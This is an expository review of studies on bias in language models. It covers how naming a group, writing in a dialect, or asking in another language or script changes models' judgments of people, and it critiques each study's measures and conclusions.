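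The choice of comparison can reverse the apparent bias. For the models in the last row, a tester who compared "gay cousin" with plain "cousin" would probably conclude that they favor gay people. Comparing "gay cousin" with "straight cousin" would suggest the opposite. If J is the average score, the two comparisons are related by

J(gay) − J(no marker) = [J(gay) − J(straight)] + [J(straight) − J(no marker)].

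The first bracket is the group effect, and the second is the effect of naming the usual case. In the last row, the group effect is negative, and the effect of naming the usual case is positive and larger.

Naming the usual case made the completions more positive for most models in the table, whereas naming white people led to more negative labels. Markedness therefore doesn't shift judgments in one fixed direction. The choice of words also matters, since the ten non-queer markers include "LGBT+ ally", which sounds friendly. VADER scores words from a fixed list, and many of the likely completions are neutral job names, so a few emotional words may account for much of the difference. The queer markers include both "gay" and "homosexual" in otherwise identical sentences, so the public dataset can already be used to compare those two names directly.

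Hiring tests show another difficulty with leaving a group unnamed. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), equally qualified candidates said they had a disability, said they had none, or declined to say. All the models preferred candidates who said they had no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred candidates who declined to say over those who disclosed one, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. Declining to answer is itself a signal, so a profile that never mentions disability would be a better baseline.

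Newer models can react more strongly when a prompt names the groups. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* used word association tests with a maximum bias score of 1. When the prompts named the language varieties and ethnic categories, scores rose by 0.36 on average, and larger models scored close to the maximum. The labels may have strengthened the stereotype or made it clearer to the models which words they were supposed to match.

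## Dialect and stated identity as signs of the same group

A writer can reveal that they belong to a group without naming it. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a model may judge a message in that dialect differently from the same message in standard English. A test is *overt* if the prompt names the group or the dialect, and *covert* if only the way the text is written implies the group.

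In the best-known comparison, models described Black Americans favorably when the prompt named the group, but described speakers of African American English harshly when the prompt only showed their dialect. Several later studies found instead that naming a dialect made judgments harsher. Both results can be right, because researchers named a race in the first study and a dialect in the later ones, and they asked their questions in different ways.

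### One speaker, two voices

In 1960 Wallace Lambert and his colleagues at McGill University studied what Canadians really thought of people who spoke French or English. Listeners rated recorded speakers on traits such as intelligence and kindness. They believed that every voice belonged to a different person, but the same bilingual speakers had made recordings in both languages. If listeners rated a speaker differently in the two "guises", the language was the likely reason.

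Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this test to language models and called it *matched guise probing*. An earlier version of their paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), sets out the steps:

1. Take pairs of texts that say the same thing in African American English and in standard English. The researchers used 2,019 tweets and their translations. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy".
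2. Put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "[text]" tends to be
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to an adjective, such as "lazy", as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities across all the pairs.

For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the comparison is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ P(x | text i in African American English) / P(x | text i in standard English) ].

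This is the measure used for label effects in word probabilities, but it compares two dialects instead of two labels. If "lazy" were twice as probable after the African American English version of every pair as after the other version, q would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

The exact wording of the unfinished sentence can change the probabilities, so the researchers used several wordings. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but more realistic because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar, and the researchers combined them.

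### Favorable when named, harsh when implied

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes about ethnic groups. For three of the models, the table shows the five adjectives most strongly linked with Black Americans when the prompt named the group, and the five most strongly linked with the writers of texts in African American English.

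| Model | Race named | Only dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

In the covert condition, the models' top adjectives were on average more negative than those Americans chose for Black people in 1933. In the overt condition, every model except GPT-2 chose more positive adjectives than people had in any of the human studies.

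GPT-2 is also the only model in the table not trained on human ratings. To see whether such training could explain the gap, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no such training. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average adjective in the overt condition rose from −0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. In the covert condition, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 was not significant. The gap between the conditions grew from 0.93 to 2.08.

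The figures support a plainer description than the researchers' conclusion that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism. Raters can easily spot an insult to Black Americans and mark it down, but they are less likely to notice that a model judges a writer more harshly because of dialect. Training then improves the answers that raters object to and leaves the others mostly unchanged.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models' decisions by having them match occupations to writers. The jobs least associated with African American English included psychologist, professor and economist, and the jobs most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

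A dialect can be real evidence about who wrote a text, so a model that uses it to guess the writer's job is not necessarily making a mistake. If discrimination has kept speakers of African American English out of universities, the model's guesses could reflect an actual pattern. But an employer who used those guesses to choose between applicants would be repeating the discrimination.

The results on crime cannot be defended in this way. The researchers told the models that someone was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a text by the defendant as the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard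 English.

A tweet about bad dreams has no bearing on guilt in either dialect, so these gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 points are errors. The overall rates mean much less, because the models had to choose between "convicted" and "acquitted" with no evidence. They convicted most defendants, but we can infer little from that about how a model would handle a real case file.

### Names and dialect in nineteen newer models

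The gap has not disappeared since GPT-4 was released in 2023. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. He used two covert cues for the same group, first names and dialect. In one experiment, the models read 211 short biographies in which only the person's first name changed. In the other, they read 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in African American English and in standard English. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts, and Törnberg compared how often they answered yes.

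| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −0.060 | −0.148 |

All 19 models were more willing to hire people with Black names but less willing to hire people who wrote in African American English. An auditor who tested hiring with names alone would have concluded that the models slightly favored Black applicants.

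Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Researchers have long sent employers identical résumés under different names and found that applicants with minority names get fewer callbacks. Anyone can repeat that test on a model. This explanation resembles the one for GPT-3.5, but it is still a guess, because Törnberg didn't compare the models before and after post-training.

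Most of the name effects were small. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average difference was 0.012, and the difference was statistically significant for only one model. The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all judged the same biographies and names, and an odd choice of name could have pushed them all in the same direction.

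The largest dialect gaps were −0.774 for whether a text had a professional tone and −0.688 for whether its author seemed educated. Törnberg argues that nothing about the dialect justifies these gaps, because African American English follows rules as strictly as standard English does. But tone depends on wording, and his dialect versions contained "ain't" and dropped the final g from words ending in "-ing", which many readers would find informal in anyone's writing. The gaps for hireability and for intelligence (−0.179) are better evidence of bias, because they concern the person, and a casual introduction shows very little about how intelligent someone is.

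### When naming a dialect makes the judgment harsher

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) presented two writers to ten models. In the overt condition, the prompt said only that one wrote in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Bavarian or Low German. In the covert condition, the prompt showed a passage from a dialect edition of Wikipedia and the same passage in standard German.

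The models then divided a list of adjectives between the two writers. The bias score was

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite) − 1.

If four of the five adjectives given to the dialect writer meant "uneducated" and four of the five given to the other writer meant "educated", the score would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. In a second task, the models recommended, for example, which writer should visit the farmworkers' stall at a job fair and which should visit the psychiatrists' stall.

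The researchers compared the overt and covert scores for each of the ten models on six traits, or 60 comparisons per task. For adjectives, 44 of the differences were significant, and naming the dialect produced the higher score in 70% of those. For recommendations, 52 were significant, and naming the dialect produced the higher score in 88% of those. Naming the dialect therefore significantly increased the bias in about half of all adjective comparisons and three-quarters of all recommendation comparisons.

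The covert condition, in which the prompt only showed the text, also produced harsh judgments. On the trait "uneducated", GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 in that condition and 0.98 when the prompt named the dialect. The German results are consistent with the finding that a dialect alone can lead to harsh judgments, but they contradict the idea that models are careful whenever a prompt is explicit.

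Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, returned to the 2,019 American tweets. They had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Sometimes the model rated one tweet at a time, and sometimes it rated both versions of a tweet together. In the overt condition, the prompt also said which dialect each tweet was in. The researchers measured bias by

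d = (average difference between the two versions' ratings) / (standard deviation of the differences).

Rating the two versions together generally increased the bias. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52%. A higher d could mean more consistent differences rather than larger ones, but the average absolute gap also grew for many traits.

Naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the models rated the two versions of a tweet together, but it reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B when they rated one tweet at a time. Kondapally and colleagues conclude that naming a dialect often amplifies bias, but their results support this mainly for direct comparisons.

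Naming the language varieties and people's ethnic backgrounds also raised models' bias scores in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. The models assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to one of two people, such as Mohamed and Thomas. The labels made no difference to the answers of 40 Dutch speakers who did a similar task.

That contrast does not show that names affect models more than people, because the Dutch speakers' scores had little room to rise. They already scored 0.84 out of 1, and in 100 of 160 completed tests they sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had probably recognized the two categories without the labels. The test also measures association rather than dislike, and connecting the Straattaal word for money, "doekoe", with Mohamed is not an insult.

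The name "Straattaal", which means "street language", could have contributed to the effect. A researcher introduced it in 1999, the people who speak this way did not originally use it, and critics dislike its connotations. A test with a more neutral name might give a different result.

### Is it the label or the comparison?

The experiments differ in what they name, whether the dialect itself remains in the prompt, and whether the model compares two people or texts.

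| Study | What the overt prompt names | Dialect still in the prompt? | How the model judges | Effect of naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Race | No | One at a time | More favorable |
| Bui and colleagues | Dialect | No | Two together | Usually more biased |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Yes | One at a time | Less biased in two of three models |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect | Yes | Two together | More biased in two of three models |
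| *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes* | Language variety and ethnic background | Yes | Two together | Stronger association |

The results could be reconciled if models respond differently to the name of a race than to the name of a dialect. Developers put much more work into stopping racist answers than into stopping insults to people who speak Bavarian, so a model may avoid negative judgments after "Black" but still make them after "Bavarian dialect". Bui and colleagues observe that safety work has largely overlooked dialect, which fits this explanation.

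The Dutch experiment does not fit this explanation well, because its prompts named ethnic backgrounds as well as language varieties and the bias still rose. The results for the American tweets also fit poorly. The dialect's full name, African American Vernacular English, includes the name of the group, so it should have made the models more careful too. It did so for only two of them, and only when they rated one tweet at a time.

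The format of the question could explain the results in the table at least as well. Every increase in bias occurred when a model compared two people or texts. When two versions of the same message appear together, they differ only in dialect, and a label draws more attention to that difference. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case, because the same label increased its bias in comparisons and reduced it in the other format.

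*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for nationality. Its questions compare two people or families, such as whether an Indian family's home or an Iraqi family's home is hard to sell because it smells. The only correct answer is that the question doesn't give enough information. The researchers then replaced the nationalities with first names, such as Santhosh and Hussein. GPT-4o made 68% as many errors with names as with nationalities, and GPT-4o-mini made 76% as many. The experiment didn't test dialect, but the models again did worse when the group was stated openly, and they again had to compare two options.

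Names also convey less information than nationalities. "Mohammed" is one of the most common names for newborn boys in Britain, so a model can't reliably infer a nationality from it. Nor does every remaining error reflect a stereotype, because a model could pick either family at random. Pelosio and colleagues therefore also calculated

bias = (share of wrong answers) × (2 × share of those that fit the stereotype − 1),

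which is zero if the wrong answers are evenly split. With names, the score was 9% for Claude Haiku and 3.5% for the larger Claude Sonnet. A model that answered wrongly 30% of the time would score 9% if 65% of its wrong answers fit the stereotype.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by naming the race, the dialect, both or neither, and having the model judge the same texts alone and in pairs. Every question would have to be about the writer, because Kondapally and colleagues asked about the content of tweets while Hofmann and colleagues asked about the people who wrote them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

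### Does the cue matter more than the group?

Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for advice to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. They found a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. This suggests that the kind of cue mattered more than the group.

Suppose a note saying that the user's name is Tyrone makes a model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor for weight loss but less likely to recommend seeing one for a cough. A correlation of 0.98 means that a note with a typically White name would change the two answers in nearly the same way. Much of the shift must therefore come from the presence of the note rather than from the race the name suggests. An earlier conversation with a Black user might change the answers quite differently.

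Some kinds of cue agreed with each other much more than others:

| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| First names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| First names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| African American English and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

Dialect's low correlation with other cues may be partly due to noise. For each request, the researchers averaged the answers over 100 names per race from each list, but they had only one translation into African American English. An average over fewer answers is less precise, which lowers its correlation with other measures. This can't fully explain the result, because there were as many earlier conversations as names, and they still correlated with other cues at only 0.70.

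Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some cues signal race much more strongly than others. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 recognized more than 99% of Black users from an explicit statement. They recognized only 14.5% and 9.7%, respectively, from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. The figure for names ranged from about 5% to 36%, depending on the model and the list of names.

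This makes the main finding less surprising. A model that doesn't pick up a user's race can't treat him differently because of it, so a weak cue will produce similar answers for Black and White users. With explicit statements, which most models understood, the correlation between answers for the two groups fell to 0.89, not far above the 0.84 between names and explicit statements for the same group. The cue still mattered more than the group, but the difference was much smaller than the one between 0.98 and 0.66.

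The other explanation is that cues change the text in ways that have nothing to do with race. Earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read, for instance, and African American English made them easier by a standard formula that counts the length of words and sentences. To compare these influences, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

answer = a × (race the model guessed) + b × (race the cue signaled) + c × (reading grade) + (a constant for each request).

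For salary advice, GPT-5.2 suggested $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, and Llama suggested $427 more. The race the researchers meant to signal made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the model's own guess. GPT-5.2 also suggested $254 less for each additional grade of reading difficulty. These correlations don't prove that the guess caused the advice, because some feature of the text could have influenced both.

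OLMo provides the most striking evidence that a dialect can affect a model's answers other than by signaling race. When asked, it never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of either other model. The researchers caution that a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal everything that influences it, but it would still be rash to assume that OLMo was reacting to race.

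### Stating an identity can change more than the identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete fragments of Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. Some requests stated that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. Others omitted this and phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. All versions of a request used the same fragment.

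One of the models, Gemma 3, often failed to complete the fragment, and it failed 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. The two requests differed by a single word, so this is a clear group effect. When the request used African American English instead, the gap almost disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets around the model's safety training.

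Their own counts suggest a different interpretation. Of 1,743 failures, only 38 were outright refusals. In the rest, the model was evasive, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| Request | Evasive answers |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| User says he is White or Singaporean | 424 on average |
| African American English, no statement | 116 |
| Standard English, no statement | 95 |
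| Singaporean English, no statement | 16 |

The 424 is half of what remains after subtracting the other four figures from the total. African American English produced slightly more evasive answers than standard English, so the dialect is very unlikely to have made the model more willing to answer. The big difference is between requests with a personal statement and those without one, and it appears even when the user said he was White. The statement also mentioned a job, and in one answer the model wished the user luck with his sales work. A request that gave the job but not the race would show how much of the increase came from stating an identity.

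### What else a dialect conveys

The strongest objection to comparing overt and covert conditions is that a dialect isn't a label for a group. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some people who speak it aren't Black. A dialect can also suggest a writer's region or class, or how formal the occasion is. Personal names can likewise suggest class as well as race.

If a model describes Black Americans as brilliant and the writer of a particular tweet as rude, the two descriptions therefore don't contradict each other, and the difference between them isn't strictly a label effect. But it does show that a developer can't assume a model that answers politely about a group will treat the group's members fairly.

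Matched texts address part of the objection. Both versions have the same content, so content can't explain why a model judges their writers differently. Matching is enough for some questions, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Class and region have no more to do with guilt than race does, so it doesn't matter which of them the dialect suggested.

But two texts with the same meaning can differ in style. The tweet about bad dreams includes "cus they be feelin too real", which the translation changes to "because they feel too real". "They be feelin" is a feature of the dialect, while people of every background write "cus". The translation removes both, so a model that judges the standard version more favorably could be responding to casual spelling rather than dialect.

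Hofmann and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing Appalachian English, another American dialect with low prestige, and texts with random errors. They found that neither a general dislike of dialects nor a general dislike of nonstandard text adequately explained the results. They also tested features of African American English separately, such as "be" for habitual actions, and each one evoked the stereotypes. Bui and colleagues similarly found that models were more biased against German dialects than against standard German with random errors, on every trait except friendliness. However, random errors are a poor substitute for casual writing, because people who write casually don't scramble their words.

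Nigerian English offers another way to separate the effect of a writer's group from that of their style. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin suggest the same nationality, but the standard form is the prestigious one used in schools and offices, while many people dismiss Pidgin as broken English. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) translated 260 American tweets into both, using a language model and two Nigerian reviewers. They then measured the probabilities that ten models assigned to various adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate.

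The researchers conclude that Pidgin received the harshest treatment overall. It did greatly increase the probability of some negative words, such as "corrupt" for tenants and "foreign" for neighbors. But it also made positive adjectives more probable, and for roommates it raised "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount. Subtracting the average q for positive adjectives from the average q for negative ones removes any general tendency to make adjectives more probable:

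| Negative minus positive, compared with standard American English | Tenant | Neighbor | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

By this measure, the models were clearly harsher on African American English, barely harsher on Pidgin, and more favorable to Nigerian Standard English than to American. Abdullah and Orji report that the models disfavored Nigerian Standard English when judging neighbors and roommates. But they averaged q over all the adjectives, so a fall in "dangerous" counted as a penalty just as a fall in "welcoming" did. Separating the positive adjectives from the negative ones removes the apparent reversal.

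The effects are small. The researchers also compared people who like red with people who like blue, and the differences between dialects were only modestly larger than the differences between these two groups. The figures for Pidgin could easily be noise.

The two Nigerian varieties produced different results, so the models can't have been reacting only to nationality or race. The style of the text must matter as well. The texts in Nigerian Standard English were also more predictable to the models than the American ones, which suggests that the models may have favored conventional, formal writing without connecting it with Nigeria.

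A third version of each American tweet, with the informal spelling but standard grammar ("cus they feel too real"), would help separate dialect from casual style. If models judged its writer about as harshly as the writer of the original, the casual spelling would explain most of the gap. If they judged its writer about as favorably as the writer of the standard version, the gap would come from the grammar of African American English, and the case that models hold the dialect against its speakers would be much stronger.

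## The language in which the question is asked

Unlike a change of dialect, which keeps most of a message's words, translation replaces nearly all of them. But a question about whether Germans are honest is about the same people in English and in Thai.

When researchers test a model in another language, they usually change both the group's name and the language of the rest of the question. For example, "Are Germans honest?" becomes "Sind Deutsche ehrlich?" Separating the two changes is useful because the language of a question is a clue to who is asking, while an unfamiliar form of a name may be harder for the model to recognize.

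### Translating the whole question

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The models scored topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", 20 times per topic in each of four languages. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower in Arabic, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general scored higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed little. In Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer in all 20 samples, which it did in no other language.

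Across languages, scores had an average standard deviation of 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus. Random differences between reruns are unlikely to produce that much variation, because even if single answers had a standard deviation of 10 points, averages of 20 answers would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 (10/√20). But these scores are for topics, and a low score for homosexuality doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion of gay people.

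The language of a conversation also affects a model's tone. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations in Claude's 20 most used languages. Claude labeled each of its answers with the values it expressed, from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy, and the researchers condensed these into four scales. After they controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the scale from warmth to rigor was among those that varied most between languages. Answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. But general warmth can't explain the Arabic scores in the LessWrong test, because it should have raised the score for homosexuality too.

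Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, studied stereotypes about people more directly. They asked 23 models for short stories about a character with one given trait, such as being Muslim or having a low income. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. With 79 traits and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, which makes over 650,000 in total. The researchers then looked for other traits that the models gave these characters unusually often, using the measure

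Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b).

If 10% of all characters had little schooling but 30% of Christian characters did, the lift would be 3. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which of these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, for example, models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as having little education. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a language's majority groups in that language, and more about its protected minorities.

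The first of these results may be partly due to missed detections, because each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language. If every association were equally strong in all ten languages, but the statistical test had only a 20% chance of detecting it in each, 64% of the associations detected at all would appear in only one or two languages. Missed detections would not systematically favor majorities over minorities, so the change in targets is better evidence that language matters.

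Christians were an exception, because models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly of Christian background than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the typical "Christian" in a story differs between languages, and in English is often a working-class Latin American immigrant. If so, even an accurate translation of a group's name can change which members of the group a model writes about.

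### Indian groups in English and Indian languages

Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, compared six languages using 27 Indian identity groups, such as Dalits and Sikhs. Six open models, including GPT-2, read sentences with a missing word and a choice of stereotyped and opposite endings. The bias score was the average of

max(0, L(opposite) − L(stereotype)),

where L is lower for endings that the model finds more probable. The scores ran from 1.30 in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online in India, to 1.46 in Bengali.

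Bhatnagar's study gives little support for a general rule that models are more biased in Indian languages. Bhatnagar concludes from pairwise tests that bias was lowest in English, but English had a higher average score (1.40) than Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish. The scoring formula also counts erratic answers as bias. A model with differences of +3 and −3 on two sentences scores 1.5, although it doesn't favor the stereotype overall. In four other models, which convert words into numbers for search systems, the associations were strongest in English.

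Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, provide better evidence about current models. They asked nine models for advice on salaries, raises and prices, and changed only the caste, religion, region or other identity mentioned in the request. A bilingual speaker wrote the requests in English and Hinglish. For two identities that received the figures S₁ and S₂, the gap was

|S₁ − S₂| / ((S₁ + S₂)/2) × 100%.

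| Model | Average gap in English | Average gap in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Sarvam 105B | 39.8% | 36.0% |

Of the nine models, five had smaller gaps in Hinglish than in English, three had larger ones, and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Language could also affect which groups ranked higher. Models ranked city and country dwellers fairly consistently in English and Hinglish, but their rankings of religions agreed only weakly between the two languages.

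Other rankings change less with the language. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) compared ratings of people from 34 Chinese regions in Chinese and in English. The rank correlation between the two languages, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.75 for every model. For competence, it exceeded 0.90 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 gave lower ratings overall in English. The researchers regard this as unimportant because they were comparing regions, but it would matter to someone whose employer asked the model about him in English and compared his score with a fixed pass mark.

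The language of a question can change the size of a bias even when the direction stays mostly the same. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) found that a person's gender affected the decisions of 11 models about twice as much in Mandarin as in English (0.154 against 0.079). Religious appearance affected decisions slightly less in Mandarin (0.176 against 0.210).

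### How much is due to the translation?

Translating a question also rewords it, so an effect of language has to exceed the variation that rewording alone produces. Translators sometimes also have to choose between labels. Arabic has a neutral term for homosexuality and another that literally means "sexual deviance", so an effect of the chosen label could be mistaken for an effect of the language.

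*Lost in Translation* tested ten small models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Each item paired a stereotyped sentence or answer with its opposite, and a score of 0.5 meant that the model assigned both the same likelihood. The average score was 0.536 in English. Every model scored lower in every other language, with average drops ranging from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. Rewording the English items typically moved the average by 0.008, about as much as translating them into Spanish but much less than translating them into Hindi.

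Poor translations explain only a little of the drop. Beyond the effect of rewording, it averaged 0.020 for all translations and 0.018 for the faithful ones.

Opposite preferences may have canceled out in the lower Hindi average, so it doesn't show that the models were less biased in Hindi. Across all the languages, an item's English score correlated only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 with its score after rewording in English. When the researchers reworded the Hindi items in Hindi, the correlation was 0.84. The Hindi answers were thus consistent with one another but followed a different pattern from the English ones.

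*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used machine translation, found significantly more bias in Arabic and Spanish than in English, while *Lost in Translation* found lower bias scores in both. The studies used different tests and models, so neither disproves the other, but their disagreement is a good reason to distrust any general ranking of languages by bias.

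Researchers can avoid translation by using texts that people wrote in each language. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, and translates only the search terms. Across six models, choices still differed by language and were most lopsided in Spanish for gender and in German for race and religion. But Spanish and German users wrote about different things, so the posts differ in content as well as language.

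### Changing only the script of a name

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, come closest to separating the language of a question from the script of a name. They combined first and last names into 5,000 full names for each of nine ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 then predicted each person's score in a math competition and rated the person's authenticity. English prompts used names in Latin letters. Chinese and Thai prompts used each name once in Latin letters and once in the script of the prompt. The five combinations of language and script produced about 900,000 answers.

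The table compares GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the nine groups in math.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Names in Latin letters, different prompt languages | 0.94 |
| Names in Chinese characters and names in Thai script | 0.97 |
| Names in Latin letters and names in either other script | 0.66 |

Translating the prompt barely affected the ranking as long as the names stayed in Latin letters, but writing the names in another script had a much larger effect. In Thai prompts, Chinese names ranked first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai script. Ranks can exaggerate such changes, because a small difference in scores can move a group several places.

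DeepSeek's math rankings changed little with the label. All correlations between conditions were 0.90 or above, and Black names came last in every condition.

Ratings of authenticity depended more on the script. In Thai prompts, DeepSeek ranked Thai names fifth when they were written in Latin letters and first when they were written in Thai script. A Thai name in Latin letters is unusual in a Thai sentence and may suggest that the person lives abroad. This could justify a different guess about where someone lives, but not about how sincere or good at math they are.

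Part of the effect may come from how models process names in different scripts rather than from attitudes. A model splits text into pieces called tokens, and it may split the same name differently in another script. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), names averaged 16.5 tokens in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and 5.7 in their usual Latin spelling. The extra splitting was only weakly correlated (0.12 to 0.15) with how much Latin letters helped a model match the name to the right person or thing. Familiarity with the usual spelling may matter more. If a model doesn't recognize a Chinese name in Thai script, it can't apply its usual stereotype about Chinese people and math.

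The effect of a script can also be mistaken for political bias. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, had 11 models choose an employee from ten names common in mainland China and ten common in Taiwan. Most models favored the Taiwanese names. But when the researchers changed only the script of the same name, between the mainland's Simplified characters and Taiwan's Traditional ones, the preference reversed for most models. The researchers attribute the original result to the models' preferences for particular characters and to differences in tokens. That result is therefore weak evidence that the models prefer Taiwanese people.

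### Why the language of the question matters

One explanation is that the training text in each language contains different attitudes. If so, a model's judgments should follow the views of people who write in the language of the question, and models from different companies should shift in the same direction. The Arabic scores for religion and homosexuality fit this explanation, as does the way harmful stories shift toward local minorities.

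Models' answers about disputed history also vary with the language of the question. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, asked 13 models about 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement was that most people in Transylvania were Romanian in 1918, when Romania and Hungary both claimed the region. Answers to it in Hungarian had an agreement score of only 0.38 with the consensus across models and languages. Answers in the four languages agreed almost perfectly on whether Romania's wartime regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. The models gave consistent answers across four reruns in only 75% to 81% of cases, but random variation alone would not concentrate disagreement between languages on the questions that divide these countries.

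Yet models don't simply repeat the opinions of a language's speakers. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), Piper paid people to translate 15 questions into five languages, then put the questions to three models. In every language, the models strongly rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, which many people around the world accept. Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English before answering in another language. Reasoning in English could reduce the influence of each language's training text, whether or not models share internal representations across languages.

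A second explanation is that post-training works less well in some languages. If so, models should refuse less often and show more stereotypes in languages with little training data. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 prompts in English and none of the Swahili versions. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that a language's share of the pretraining data helps predict how well training against stereotypes in English carries over to that language.

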